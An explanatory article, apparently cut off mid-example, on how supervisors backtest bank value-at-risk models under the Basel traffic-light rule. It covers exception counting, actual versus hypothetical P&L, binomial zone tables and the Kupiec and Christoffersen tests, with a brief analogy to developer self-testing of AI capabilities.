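# Backtesting bank value-at-risk models: the traffic-light rule and what it offers for AI capability claims

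## The risk forecast that banks make and supervisors check

Backtesting, in banking, means comparing a risk model's past forecasts with the gains and losses that followed. Large banks do this for every trading day under rules from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of supervisors and central banks. The bank's model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and a day later the bank knows what it made or lost. A day when the loss exceeds the forecast is called an exception. A bank with too many exceptions must hold more capital, meaning shareholders' funds and similar resources that absorb losses. The scheme is commonly called the traffic-light rule because it sorts the yearly count of exceptions into green, yellow and red zones.

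### The trading book

The rule applies to only part of a bank. Most banks mainly make loans and keep them until the borrowers repay, and those loans belong to the banking book. The Basel Committee's *Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) defined the trading book as positions that a bank holds for short-term resale or to profit from short-term price moves, positions that arise from broking and market making (standing ready to buy from customers and sell to them), and hedges of any of these. The amendment also covered currency and commodity risk anywhere in the bank.

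Intent is hard to police, so a bank could put a position in whichever book requires less capital. The Basel Committee's current text, *Boundary between the banking book and the trading book*, keeps the test of purpose and adds lists of what belongs in each book. Loans to households and small firms, unlisted shares and directly owned property must go in the banking book. Listed shares and market-making positions go in the trading book unless the bank persuades its supervisor otherwise. Supervisors allow later moves between the books only in extraordinary circumstances, and if a move lowers the bank's capital requirement, the bank must hold the difference as a surcharge.

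A bank must value everything in its trading book daily and record the change as profit or loss, so a backtest can compare each forecast with its outcome within a day. With a thirty-year mortgage, the lender may wait years to learn whether it judged the borrower well.

### What value-at-risk states

The forecast is a value-at-risk (VaR) figure, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. A bank that reports a one-day 99% VaR of $2.4 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Many descriptions, including *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997), speak of the "maximum" the bank can lose with a given degree of confidence. The word is a little misleading, because a bank with an accurate model should still expect to lose more than this "maximum" two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days.

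Historical simulation is the easiest way of computing VaR to follow by hand. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares that track a stock index, and euros worth $50 million. It looks up how much the index and the euro moved on each of the past 250 trading days. For each day it then works out what *today's* holdings would gain or lose if the same moves happened again tomorrow. That gives 250 imagined results, which the bank ranks from worst to best. The bottom of the list might look like this:

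| Past day | Share index | Euro | Result on today's holdings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3.1% | −0.4% | −$3.3 million |
| B | −2.6% | −0.6% | −$2.9 million |
| C | −2.5% | +0.2% | −$2.4 million |
| D | −1.8% | −0.8% | −$2.2 million |
| E | −2.3% | +0.6% | −$2.0 million |

One per cent of 250 days is 2.5 days, so the cut-off falls between two entries. Two days (0.8%) were worse than day C, and three (1.2%) were worse than day D. Day C's loss, the third-worst, is therefore the smallest in the list that the portfolio would have exceeded on no more than 1% of days, and the bank reports it as a VaR of $2.4 million. With 200 days, 1% is exactly two days. *Value at Risk and Bank Capital Management* gives a 200-day example in which the three worst falls are 4.1%, 4.7% and 6.95%. The VaR is 4.1%, because two days were worse.

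In this example, shares fell further on day E than on day D, but the bank lost less because the euro rose. The method therefore accounts for diversification without anyone having to estimate how shares and currencies move together. VaR also depends on the bank's current positions. If the bank doubled both holdings this afternoon, its VaR would double to $4.8 million, whatever it owned last year. But VaR doesn't measure the size of the losses beyond it. If the bank had lost $33 million on day A instead of $3.3 million, it would still report a VaR of $2.4 million.

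The forecast also depends on which past days are in the sample. Once day A is more than 250 trading days old, it drops out. If a quiet day takes its place, the third-worst loss becomes $2.2 million, and reported risk falls by 8% although the bank's holdings have not changed. The Basel Committee described the trade-off in *An Internal Model-Based Approach to Market Risk Capital Requirements* (1995). A short sample reacts quickly to new turbulence but can give a very low figure after a long calm, whereas a long sample reacts slowly when markets change.

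Banks have other methods. The variance-covariance method summarizes past price moves as volatilities and correlations and calculates the loss from them. Monte Carlo simulation values the portfolio under a large number of random price scenarios. The 1996 amendment let banks choose their method but fixed the settings: a new VaR every day, a 99% level, at least one year of past data, and a data update at least every three months. It also required a loss over ten trading days when setting capital, since a bank may not be able to sell quickly in a bad market. Banks could estimate this by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which turns $2.4 million into roughly $7.6 million. The backtest itself uses the one-day figure.

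### Why supervisors accepted the banks' own models

The first Basel capital rules, of 1988, dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers would fail to repay. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed adding a charge for market risk, the risk of losses from price movements, calculated with one fixed formula for all banks. The banks accepted the charge but disliked the formula. According to the Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995), they complained that it gave too little credit for diversification and no reward for measuring risk well. They also said that the more sophisticated banks would have to pay for two parallel systems, the supervisor's and their own, and that their own was far more accurate.

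The complaint about diversification had merit. Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, point out that adding up separate charges for each type of risk requires too much capital from a bank whose risks partly offset one another. For the bank in the example, the total charge would be set as if the shares and the euros always had their large losses on the same days.

Before giving way, the Committee tested banks' models in the second half of 1994. It sent fifteen banks the same portfolio of about 350 positions and had each compute a ten-day 99% VaR for the same date. The Basel Committee reported that the raw answers were "quite disparate". Some of the spread came from ambiguities in how banks entered the portfolio and from differences in how finely they treated options. After allowing for this, slightly over half of the answers were reasonably close together, but the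 rest still differed a good deal. Some banks used only a few months of past data and others several years, and they combined currency, interest-rate and share risks into a total in different ways. The choice between historical simulation and variance-covariance, however, made no systematic difference.

The test gave little support for trusting the models, because it measured how closely the fifteen banks agreed with each other, and they could all agree and still be wrong. The Committee nevertheless found the results reassuring enough to go ahead, with common settings to narrow the spread. The one-year minimum for past data comes directly from this exercise.

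The final amendment of January 1996 let a bank use either the standardised approach, a revised version of the fixed formula, or, with its supervisor's explicit approval, its own model (the internal models approach). The purpose, according to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996), was to provide "an explicit capital cushion" for price risks, particularly those from trading. Approval depended on the bank's organisation as well as the model's mathematics. The bank needed a risk-control unit independent of its traders, had to use the model in its daily risk management, and had to run stress tests, which estimate the losses from events such as a repeat of the 1987 stock market crash. A bank that had adopted a model could not normally return to the standardised approach, which made it harder to switch to whichever method required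 less capital at the time.

Hendricks and Hirtle, then vice presidents at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expected only a modest effect on the amount of capital banks would hold. They thought the main gain would be that required capital would follow each bank's true risks more closely than any uniform measure could.

### The supervisor's information problem

That gain depends on the bank reporting honestly, and the bank has a reason not to. Required capital is a multiple of reported VaR, so reducing the example bank's reported VaR from $2.4 million to $1.2 million would roughly halve the capital it needs for those positions. The bank could lower the figure without falsifying anything, by using data from a calm period, leaving out a risk factor or making a convenient assumption about how prices move together. Each choice might be technically defensible, and the supervisor has to judge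 it with less understanding of the model than the bank's specialists have. Daripa and Varotto warn that banks might misrepresent their risk unless the regulator makes sure the model is accurate. In 1995, the Basel Committee also warned against creating "a bias in favour of less rigorous assumptions".

The evidence on how banks respond to this incentive is mixed. Ewerhart (2002) started from studies in which banks tended to overstate their market risk to supervisors, even though this restricts their own trading, and attributed this to supervisors knowing less than banks. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found the opposite among banks under pressure. After a bank's equity capital falls, its losses exceed its self-reported risk levels substantially more often in the following quarter. Both findings can hold, because a bank with ample capital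 may willingly hold some extra to avoid trouble with its supervisor, while a bank short of capital has none to spare.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) has the bank compare each day's VaR with the trading result that follows. For the bank in the example, a loss of $1.9 million the next day is within the forecast, while a loss of $2.7 million counts as an exception. The supervisor counts the exceptions in the latest 250 trading days. Up to four have no consequence, five or more normally raise the bank's capital requirement, and at ten the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. In the most serious cases, the supervisor can forbid the bank to use its model to calculate its capital requirement.

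This gives banks a reason not to report a VaR that is too low. If daily results follow a normal distribution and a bank reports half its true VaR, its losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12% of days, or about 30 times a year, which no supervisor could attribute to chance. Smaller understatements are much harder to tell from bad luck. The Basel Committee acknowledged this, calling its framework "limited and imperfect" but better than pure judgement or no incentive at all. A bank that overstates its risk will have few exceptions and no penalty, but it must hold the extra capital that a high VaR requires.

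Cuoco and Liu, in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, treat the capital charge and the backtest as one mechanism for getting banks to reveal their risk, and conclude from their model that it can be very effective. The Federal Reserve Board economists Kupiec and O'Brien proposed a rule that would not require supervisors to inspect banks' models. A bank would state how much capital it was setting aside for trading and face a penalty, possibly a fine, if its losses exceeded that amount. Daripa and Varotto examine this proposal and show that a manager who wants to become a star trader may still gamble, since the shareholders would pay the fine while the managers chose the risks.

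The Committee kept to model approval and backtesting, and published the rules in January 1996. It required them to be in force by the end of 1997. In the United States, they took full effect in January 1998 for banks with trading positions above $1 billion or 10% of total assets. The backtest needs twelve months of results, so the first formal count was due by the end of 1998, with a new count every quarter after that.

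The rule has since drawn interest from people outside banking who must decide whether an AI model has reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. The Basel Committee wrote that its 1996 framework "relies heavily on the efforts of banks themselves", and judgements about AI models also depend heavily on tests that developers run on their own products. The developer knows the model best but may lose money if the model is found to have a dangerous capability. Unlike an AI developer, a bank finds out the next day whether its forecast held.

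## Which losses are compared with the forecast

A VaR figure covers the positions a bank held at the close of business. By the next evening, the bank has made trades, collected fees from customers and perhaps changed how it values some contracts. The day's profit or loss includes all of this, so it doesn't show what the original positions alone gained or lost. The bank has to calculate an outcome to compare with the forecast, and the number of exceptions depends partly on how it does so.

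### One day instead of ten

The current Basel rules have replaced the ten-day period for setting capital with one that depends on how long a bank would need to sell or hedge a position in a bad market, but the backtest still uses one-day VaR. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* says that checking forecasts over these longer periods against results over the same periods "would probably not be a meaningful exercise". A large trading bank changes its positions so much within a few days that most of the result would come from positions the forecast did not cover. A ten-day test would also give 25 separate outcomes a year instead of 250.

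The drawback is that nobody directly tests the ten-day figure that determines capital. A bank that multiplies its one-day VaR by the square root of ten assumes, roughly, that daily results are independent of each other. If losses tend to follow losses, the true ten-day risk is larger than the bank calculates, even though its one-day forecasts could still pass the backtest.

### Intraday trading and fees

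Even over one day, trading can distort the comparison. Suppose the bank from the earlier example, whose VaR is $2.4 million, loses $1.9 million on its shares and euros, which is within the forecast. Its traders lose another $0.8 million on positions they opened in the morning and closed by the afternoon. The total loss of $2.7 million exceeds VaR, although the model made no error about the positions it was given.

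Now suppose the shares and euros lose $2.7 million on a day when the bank earns $0.5 million in fees. The total loss is $2.2 million, so the day is not an exception, although the loss on the positions exceeded the forecast.

The Basel Committee described both distortions in 1996. Intraday trading makes results more volatile and so tends to add exceptions, while fee income arrives fairly steadily and tends to hide them. The two effects won't necessarily cancel out, since one depends on how the bank trades and the other on how much its customers pay.

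Some argued at the time that banks should still test against their actual results, because those are the losses a bank has to absorb. Others proposed roughly correcting for fees by subtracting the average daily result from each day's result before testing. That works if fees are about the same every day, but not if they jump when markets are busy. The Committee urged banks to become able to test both with and without changes in their positions, and left national supervisors to decide which test to emphasise.

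### Actual and hypothetical P&L

Under the current Basel text, banks must compare the forecast with both actual and hypothetical P&L. The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines actual P&L as the result from the bank's daily profit-and-loss process, including intraday trading but excluding fees and commissions. For hypothetical P&L, the bank revalues the positions it held at the end of the previous day using market data from the end of the current day, which is the same kind of calculation as in historical simulation. *Virtual Historical Simulation for estimating the conditional VaR of large portfolios* (2019) calls the hypothetical figure "clean" and the actual one "dirty", both common terms in the trade.

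| Part of the day's result | Actual P&L | Hypothetical P&L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price moves on yesterday's closing positions | Included | Included |
| Intraday trading, new and modified deals | Included | Excluded |
| Fees and commissions | Excluded | Excluded |
| Market-risk valuation adjustments updated daily | Included | Included |
| Market-risk valuation adjustments updated less often | Included | Excluded |
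| Valuation adjustments with their own capital rule | Excluded | Excluded |
| Passage of time, such as funding costs | Included | Same treatment as in the risk model's own P&L |

A valuation adjustment corrects a model's initial price for risks it left out, such as the chance that the other party to a derivative contract will fail to pay. Banks hold capital for that risk under a separate rule, so they leave the adjustment for it out of both measures. They must also leave out the accounting gains they record when their own creditworthiness worsens and their debts fall in value. Otherwise, a bank in trouble could set those gains against its trading losses.

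The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter with the backtesting rules, forbids banks from smoothing adjustments that they don't calculate daily. A bank that recalculates an adjustment at the end of each month must therefore count the whole change on that day, even if it causes an exception.

Hypothetical P&L is the better test of whether the bank calculated its VaR properly. But if a bank's traders took large positions every morning and closed them before evening, the bank would report a small VaR every night. Its hypothetical losses might never exceed that VaR, even if it actually lost far more on some days. Only actual P&L would show those losses. The Committee says it keeps actual P&L as a second measure because it can reveal trading volatility that a correctly calculated VaR misses.

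### Which days count as exceptions

The bank counts exceptions separately for actual and hypothetical P&L and uses the larger count. A bank with three exceptions on actual P&L and six on hypothetical P&L has a count of six. The bank doesn't add the two counts, even if the exceptions fall on different days. In an extreme case, a bank could have four exceptions on each measure, all on separate days. Its losses would have exceeded VaR on eight days by one measure or the other, but its official count would be four, which is in the green zone.

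A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't produce either the P&L or the VaR figure. Without this rule, a bank would have a reason to let its systems fail on a bad day. Since January 2013, US banks have had to report a daily 99% VaR and clean P&L for each significant part of their trading portfolio. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) examined ten such samples and found missing values in two of them, on 0.9% and 3.2% of trading days. If a bank's overall figures had gaps on 3.2% of days, the gaps alone would produce eight exceptions in 250 days, enough for the yellow zone. The same study found a few days on which the bank's model had given a loss the most extreme rank possible, although the loss was smaller than the VaR.

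A bank may sometimes exclude an exception from the count if a non-modellable risk factor caused the loss. A risk factor is something that moves the value of a position, such as an exchange rate or an interest rate. Supervisors treat a factor as non-modellable if it has too few real prices, meaning actual transactions or firm quotes, and the bank must then hold separate capital for it. The capital requirement for the factor must be larger than the loss. The bank must also notify its supervisor, who can object, and keep evidence of how the factor moved and that it caused the loss.

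The Basel Committee illustrates the size condition with a single trading desk that loses €1.5 million against a VaR of €1 million. The desk's separate requirement for the non-modellable factor is €0.8 million. The bank must compare this requirement alone with the whole loss, and because €0.8 million is less than €1.5 million, the exception still counts. The bank can't add VaR to the requirement first, or compare the requirement with only the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeded VaR. With a separate requirement of €1.6 million, the bank could have asked to have the exception disregarded. The desk must also have its own figure for the requirement, so it can't rely on one that the bank has calculated for all desks together.

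In 1996 the Basel Committee accepted that an exception caused by intraday trading needn't mean that the VaR model is faulty, but it still wanted supervisors to consider raising the bank's capital requirement.

### What banks used before the definitions tightened

For years, banks and their national supervisors largely chose which trading outcome to compare with VaR. A European directive of 2006 let authorities require a test on unchanged positions, a test without fees, or both. The original US rule used the whole trading result. When US agencies proposed in 2006 to exclude fees and intraday trading, most of the leading banks agreed that this would make more sense but objected that it would be extremely burdensome.

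This history comes from Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*. They also searched the 2005–2008 annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks for descriptions of the P&L that each bank used. They called a P&L contaminated if it included intraday trading or fees, and they counted items such as net interest income and underwriting revenue as fees. Of the 631 reports that discussed VaR, only 36, or just under 6%, described a P&L that excluded both. Another 22.5% excluded only intraday trading, about 1% excluded only fees, and the researchers classified the remaining 70% as including both.

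The 6% figure is probably too low, because the researchers counted a bank's P&L as contaminated unless the bank stated what it had removed, and more than half of the 631 reports gave no backtesting figures. Among the 235 reports that stated a number of exceptions, 34 used uncontaminated P&L, which is still a small minority (14%).

The exception counts differed a good deal between the two extremes:

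| | Neither fees nor intraday trading | Both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual reports with an exception count | 34 | 111 |
| Average days a year with any loss | 122 | 65 |
| Average exceptions a year | 6.12 | 2.14 |
| Median exceptions | 1 | 1 |
| Highest number of exceptions | 50 | 29 |
| Share with five or more exceptions | 23.5% | 10.8% |

The number of losing days is what one would expect if fees raise the result on most days. The average numbers of exceptions are less convincing than they look, because the typical bank in either group had just one. A single report with 50 exceptions accounts for nearly a quarter of the exceptions in the uncontaminated group, and without it the average falls to about 4.8. Frésard and colleagues also estimate that uncontaminated data would raise an average bank's market-risk capital by about 17%, but this estimate depends on the same averages, and the median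 bank would have faced no penalty with either kind of data.

Uncontaminated P&L was more common at the largest banks and in Europe, so the researchers ran a regression that controlled for size, balance sheet, trading positions, country and year. Banks with uncontaminated P&L still had about 2.4 times as many exceptions as banks that included everything, and banks that removed only intraday trading had about 1.5 times as many. The second result is a little surprising, because the Basel Committee expected that including intraday trading would add exceptions. Intraday trading at these banks, much of it on behalf of customers, probably earned money often enough to outweigh the extra volatility.

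La Caixa, a large Spanish bank, published both versions, which allows a comparison unaffected by differences between banks. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on uncontaminated P&L but only three when it included fees and intraday trading, so whether it was in the yellow or the green zone depended on which measure was used. In 2008 it had five exceptions on uncontaminated P&L and nine on the full result. The difference between the two series was positive on most days and often about as large as the uncontaminated P&L itself. It was larger still in the turbulent second half of 2008, so subtracting an average would not have removed it.

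The researchers then simulated 100,000 years of trading for a bank whose VaR model is exactly right. With uncontaminated results, the model was in the green zone 89.2% of the time. Adding a steady daily income equal to a tenth of the typical daily swing (one standard deviation) raised that share to 95.8%. Instead adding random gains and losses that raised the variance of results by 20% lowered it to 44.9%, although the model was equally accurate in all three cases.

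Both current Basel measures exclude fees, so a bank that follows the text can no longer use commission income to hide exceptions. Actual P&L still includes intraday trading, but under the larger-count rule, intraday profits can't offset exceptions on hypothetical P&L.

### What JPMorganChase leaves out

JPMorganChase's *Pillar 3 Regulatory Capital Disclosures* (2026), for the quarter ending in June 2026, describes the P&L that the bank uses for backtesting. The bank leaves out intraday trading (both for customers and to manage its own risk), fees, commissions, "other valuation adjustments" and net interest income. The result is close to hypothetical P&L. The bank describes only this measure, and at the time US agencies were still proposing to update their rules. Its treatment of interest differs from the current Basel definition of actual P&L, which includes funding costs.

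The excluded items are large. JPMorganChase notes that they may more than offset a day's backtesting gain or loss, so it could have an exception on a day when it made money overall. The bank had no exceptions in the quarter, but that is weak evidence for the model. An accurate 99% model has a better than even chance of having none in 60 trading days.

The bank also publishes a second backtest in its filings with the US securities regulator. This backtest uses the VaR that the bank uses to manage its own risk, which has a confidence level of about 95% instead of 99% and covers a somewhat different set of positions. For example, it includes derivatives that protect the bank against losses on its loans, but the regulatory VaR does not. The two backtests can give different numbers of exceptions for the same days.

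### Positions without market prices

To calculate hypothetical P&L, a bank needs yesterday's and today's values for every position. The exchange supplies both for a listed share. If the position is an unusual option that nobody has traded in weeks, the bank must calculate both values with a pricing model, and it can't observe some of the model's inputs.

The Basel Committee requires banks to use the same pricing models, market data and systems for the backtest as for the profit or loss they report each day. This prevents a bank from choosing a more favorable valuation for the backtest. However, any error in the bank's valuations also becomes part of the profit or loss that is compared with the forecast.

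Suppose the example bank values such an option at $20 million, based on its own assumption about how volatile the underlying share will be. Conditions change and buyers would now pay only $15 million, but there are no trades to show this, so the bank keeps its assumption and records no loss. If its VaR model relies on the same assumption, the model also reports little risk, and the forecast and the outcome agree day after day. When the bank sells the option for $15 million, the whole $5 million loss falls on one day, so weeks of wrong valuations produce only one exception.

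How much this matters depends on what a bank holds. Accounting rules classify assets and liabilities as level 3 if their values depend significantly on unobservable inputs. According to JPMorganChase's *Fair Value Measurement* (2026), $16.7 billion of the bank's $1,062 billion in trading assets were level 3 at the end of June 2026. That is less than 2%, but it is large relative to VaR. A 1% change in the value of those assets would be $167 million, while even the bank's ten-day VaR averaged only $209 million that quarter.

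The assumptions vary widely, with volatilities from 2% to 182% for level 3 share derivatives. The bank explains that such ranges reflect the variety of its contracts, not its uncertainty about any one of them. Most level 3 positions also have some components with observable prices, which the bank hedges with instruments that are easier to value. The valuations could therefore be right despite the wide range, but a backtest could not confirm this.

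Basel rules limit the problem in other ways. The separate capital requirement for non-modellable risk factors covers some of these positions. Banks must also periodically compare the prices in their risk models with those of the front office, where the traders work, and the back office, which checks the traders' prices. A further test compares the P&L from the risk model with the P&L from the front office's pricing models. It can detect disagreement between the two sets of models, but not a mistaken assumption they share. The Basel Committee prefers real prices for checking the data in risk models, but where these are scarce it accepts front- and back-office prices, which may be the bank's own estimates.

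## How exceptions are counted and sorted into three zones

Once the bank has identified its exceptions, the supervisor has a single count for the past 250 trading days. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions in that time, but it may produce none or six by chance. To judge a count of six, the supervisor needs to know how often an accurate model would produce six or more exceptions and how often an inaccurate model would produce six or fewer.

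### The count that an accurate model produces

If a model is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of being an exception. Suppose also that the days are independent, so an exception today makes one tomorrow neither more nor less likely. The number of exceptions then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

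P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The average count is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5.

Take two exceptions. There are 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 possible pairs of days. For any given pair, the chance that those two days are exceptions and the other 248 are not is 0.01² × 0.99²⁴⁸, or about 0.00000827. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.257, so an accurate model has exactly two exceptions in about 26% of years. The same calculation for other counts gives this table:

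| Exceptions in 250 days | Exactly this many | This many or fewer | Zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.1% | 8.11% | Green |
| 1 | 20.5% | 28.58% | Green |
| 2 | 25.7% | 54.32% | Green |
| 3 | 21.5% | 75.81% | Green |
| 4 | 13.4% | 89.22% | Green |
| 5 | 6.7% | 95.88% | Yellow |
| 6 | 2.7% | 98.63% | Yellow |
| 7 | 1.0% | 99.60% | Yellow |
| 8 | 0.3% | 99.89% | Yellow |
| 9 | 0.1% | 99.97% | Yellow |
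| 10 | 0.02% | 99.99% | Red |

The Basel Committee chose to count exceptions partly because the method is simple and needs few strong assumptions. The supervisor doesn't have to know what distribution the bank's gains and losses follow. The main assumption is that each day's outcome is independent of the others, which is often false because large losses tend to cluster when markets are turbulent.

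### Where the zones begin

The zone boundaries come from the cumulative column, which gives the probability of seeing a given number of exceptions or fewer. The yellow zone begins at the first count where this probability reaches 95%, and the red zone begins at the first count where it reaches 99.99%. For 250 days, those counts are five and ten. For a different number of days, a supervisor applies the same two percentages to a new binomial table.

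Of accurate models, 10.8% end up outside the green zone, not the 5% that the 95% threshold might suggest. The 95.88% for five exceptions includes models with exactly five, which are already in the yellow zone. Only 89.2% of accurate models have four or fewer. Starting the yellow zone at six would have reduced the false alarms to 4.1%, but more inaccurate models would have stayed green.

With a false-alarm rate of 10.8% a year, an accurate model has a 68% chance of at least one year in the yellow zone over ten separate years. The supervisor also counts every quarter, and successive counts share three-quarters of their days, so one unlucky quarter affects four counts in a row. An accurate model reaches the red zone, with ten or more exceptions, in only about one year in 4,000.

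### How often inaccurate models pass

The Committee considered four kinds of inaccurate model, with true coverage of 98%, 97%, 96% and 95%. A model with 97% coverage has exceptions on 3% of days instead of 1%, so the supervisor should expect 7.5 in a year. The Committee's binomial tables imply the following chances of landing in each zone:

| True coverage | Average exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
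| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The difference between 97% and 99% coverage is considerable in dollars. If daily results follow a normal distribution, an accurate VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and a VaR with 97% coverage is only 1.88. The example bank, whose accurate VaR is $2.4 million, would report about $1.9 million. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, calculates that capital based on such a VaR would be about 20% too low, or 27% too low if extreme gains and losses are more common than in a normal distribution. Yet a model with 97% coverage stays in the green zone in about one year in eight and avoids the red zone in 77.9% of years.

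A supervisor with only one cut-off would have to trade off rejecting accurate models (type 1 errors) against accepting inaccurate ones (type 2 errors). If the supervisor rejected every model with even one exception, 91.9% of accurate models would fail. With a cut-off of seven, only 1.4% of accurate models would fail, but 37.5% of models with 97% coverage and 76.4% of those with 98% coverage would pass. No cut-off between these two makes both kinds of error rare.

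The Committee therefore rejected a single cut-off and used three zones. A count in the green zone gives the supervisor little reason for concern, while a count in the red zone is so unlikely for an accurate model that the supervisor can presume a fault. Counts from five to nine, the middle zone, are plausible for both accurate and inaccurate models, so the supervisor asks the bank for more information before acting. The bank might provide separate backtests for parts of its trading business, which could trace the problem to one desk or one group of instruments. It might also show that an exception occurred because an overseas office misreported its positions or because the bank calculated volatility with the wrong divisor.

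In the yellow zone, the supervisor can consider evidence that the count leaves out, but this doesn't make the count more informative. The Committee overstated the green zone's reliability when it wrote that accepting these results "leads to only a small chance" of accepting an inaccurate model. The chance is small for models with 96% or 95% coverage, but a model with 98% coverage, whose VaR is about 12% too low under a normal distribution, stays green in 44% of years.

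### From a count to the chance that the model is accurate

The 10.8% is the chance that an accurate model has five or more exceptions. A supervisor looking at a bank with five exceptions wants to know the chance that the bank's model is accurate. That depends on how common inaccurate models are.

Suppose half of all models are accurate, with 99% coverage, and the other half have 97% coverage. An accurate model has exactly five exceptions in 6.7% of years, and a 97% model does in 10.9%. Among banks with five exceptions, the share with an accurate model is therefore 6.7 / (6.7 + 10.9), or 38%. The same calculation gives 65% for four exceptions (13.4% and 7.2% of years) and 6% for seven (1.0% and 14.9%).

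The share falls quickly because an exception is three times as likely under the 97% model as under the accurate one, while a day without an exception is only about 2% less likely. Replacing one ordinary day with an exception therefore multiplies the odds against the model by about three. The result also depends on what the supervisor believed before seeing the count:

| Exceptions | Half accurate, half with 97% coverage | 90% accurate, 10% with 97% coverage | Half accurate, half with 98% coverage |
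| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 85% | 98% | 61% |
| 4 | 65% | 94% | 43% |
| 5 | 38% | 85% | 27% |
| 6 | 17% | 64% | 16% |
| 7 | 6% | 37% | 8% |

If nine in ten models are accurate, a model with five exceptions has an 85% chance of being accurate, and one with seven has a 37% chance. This is a good reason to let the supervisor use judgement in the yellow zone. In the last column, a model with four exceptions is more likely than not to be inaccurate, although the bank is in the green zone.

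None of these starting shares comes from data. The half-and-half split is chosen for convenience, and real models don't come in two kinds. But a supervisor who treats five exceptions as damning, or as harmless, is also making an assumption about the starting shares.

### Kupiec's test of the count

Statisticians often measure how badly a forecast fits with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the observed data under two explanations. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, applied this to exceptions. One explanation is that the true exception rate is p = 1%. The other is that it equals the rate the bank actually had, π = x/T, for x exceptions in T days. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio:

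LR = 2 × [x ln(π / p) + (T − x) ln((1 − π) / (1 − p))]

The statistic is zero when the bank's exception rate is exactly 1%, and it grows as the rate moves away from 1% in either direction. If the model is accurate and the sample is long enough, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

With ten exceptions in 250 days, π is 4% and the statistic is 2 × [10 ln(4) + 240 ln(0.96 / 0.99)] = 2 × [13.86 − 7.39], or about 13.0. An accurate model would produce a value this high much less than 1% of the time. The statistic is about 0.77 with four exceptions, 1.96 with five and 3.56 with six, all below the 3.84 cutoff. Kupiec's test first rejects a model for too many exceptions at seven, so it would accept a model with five or six, even though those counts put a bank in the yellow zone.

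According to Campbell, Kupiec found that with one year of data, the test has a 65% chance of catching an inaccurate model with 97% coverage. This chance is the test's power. Campbell gives the cut-off as eight exceptions, but the 65% matches a cut-off of seven in 255 days. A cut-off of eight would give a power of about 50%.

Unlike the Basel zones, Kupiec's test also rejects models for having too few exceptions. A year with none gives a statistic of 5.03, above the 3.84 cutoff, even though 8.1% of accurate models have such a year. Including the 1.4% with seven or more exceptions, the test wrongly rejects about 9.5% of accurate models, nearly twice the intended 5%. The cutoff comes from the chi-squared distribution, which is a poor approximation when the expected number of exceptions is only 2.5. *Backtesting Value-at-Risk* (Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2003) recommends instead simulating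 thousands of samples from an accurate model and checking how often their statistics are at least as large as the bank's.

### When exceptions come in clusters

Both the Basel zones and Kupiec's test use only the total number of exceptions, so ten spread over a year give the same result as ten in one month. The second case is more dangerous for a bank, because a run of large losses can use up its capital before it has time to cut its positions or raise more. A supervisor would want to know that the model was failing during such a run.

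Clusters also suggest that a model reacts too slowly when markets change. Historical simulation has this fault, so its VaR tends to be too low when turbulence begins and too high after calm returns. These errors can cancel out over several years, so the model has 99% coverage on average but hardly ever on a given day. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised earlier work for testing only average coverage, even when volatility was plainly changing over time.

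Dependence between days also makes the binomial table unreliable. Campbell gives the extreme example of a model whose exceptions always come in pairs. Suppose this model still has exceptions on 1% of days, so a pair begins on about 0.5% of days. It reaches the red zone when it has five or more pairs in a year, which happens about once in 110 years, compared with once in 4,000 years for independent exceptions. The share of years outside the green zone rises much less, from 10.8% to about 13%.

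Christoffersen's test asks whether an exception is more likely on the day after another exception. The tester sorts each pair of successive days into one of four groups:

| | No exception today | Exception today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exception yesterday | N₀₀ | N₀₁ |
| Exception yesterday | N₁₀ | N₁₁ |

From these, the tester calculates three exception rates. The rate after an ordinary day is a = N₀₁ / (N₀₀ + N₀₁), the rate after an exception is b = N₁₁ / (N₁₀ + N₁₁), and the overall rate is c = (N₀₁ + N₁₁) divided by the total number of pairs. If the days are independent, a and b should both be close to c. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the two separate rates fit the data than the single one:

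LR = 2 × [N₀₀ ln((1 − a) / (1 − c)) + N₀₁ ln(a / c) + N₁₀ ln((1 − b) / (1 − c)) + N₁₁ ln(b / c)]

If there are no back-to-back exceptions, N₁₁ is zero and the last term drops out. The 5% cut-off is again 3.84.

Three hypothetical banks each have ten exceptions in 250 days. The first has one every 25 days. The second has all ten in a single month, in two runs of three days and two runs of two. The third also has all ten in a single month, but on every other trading day.

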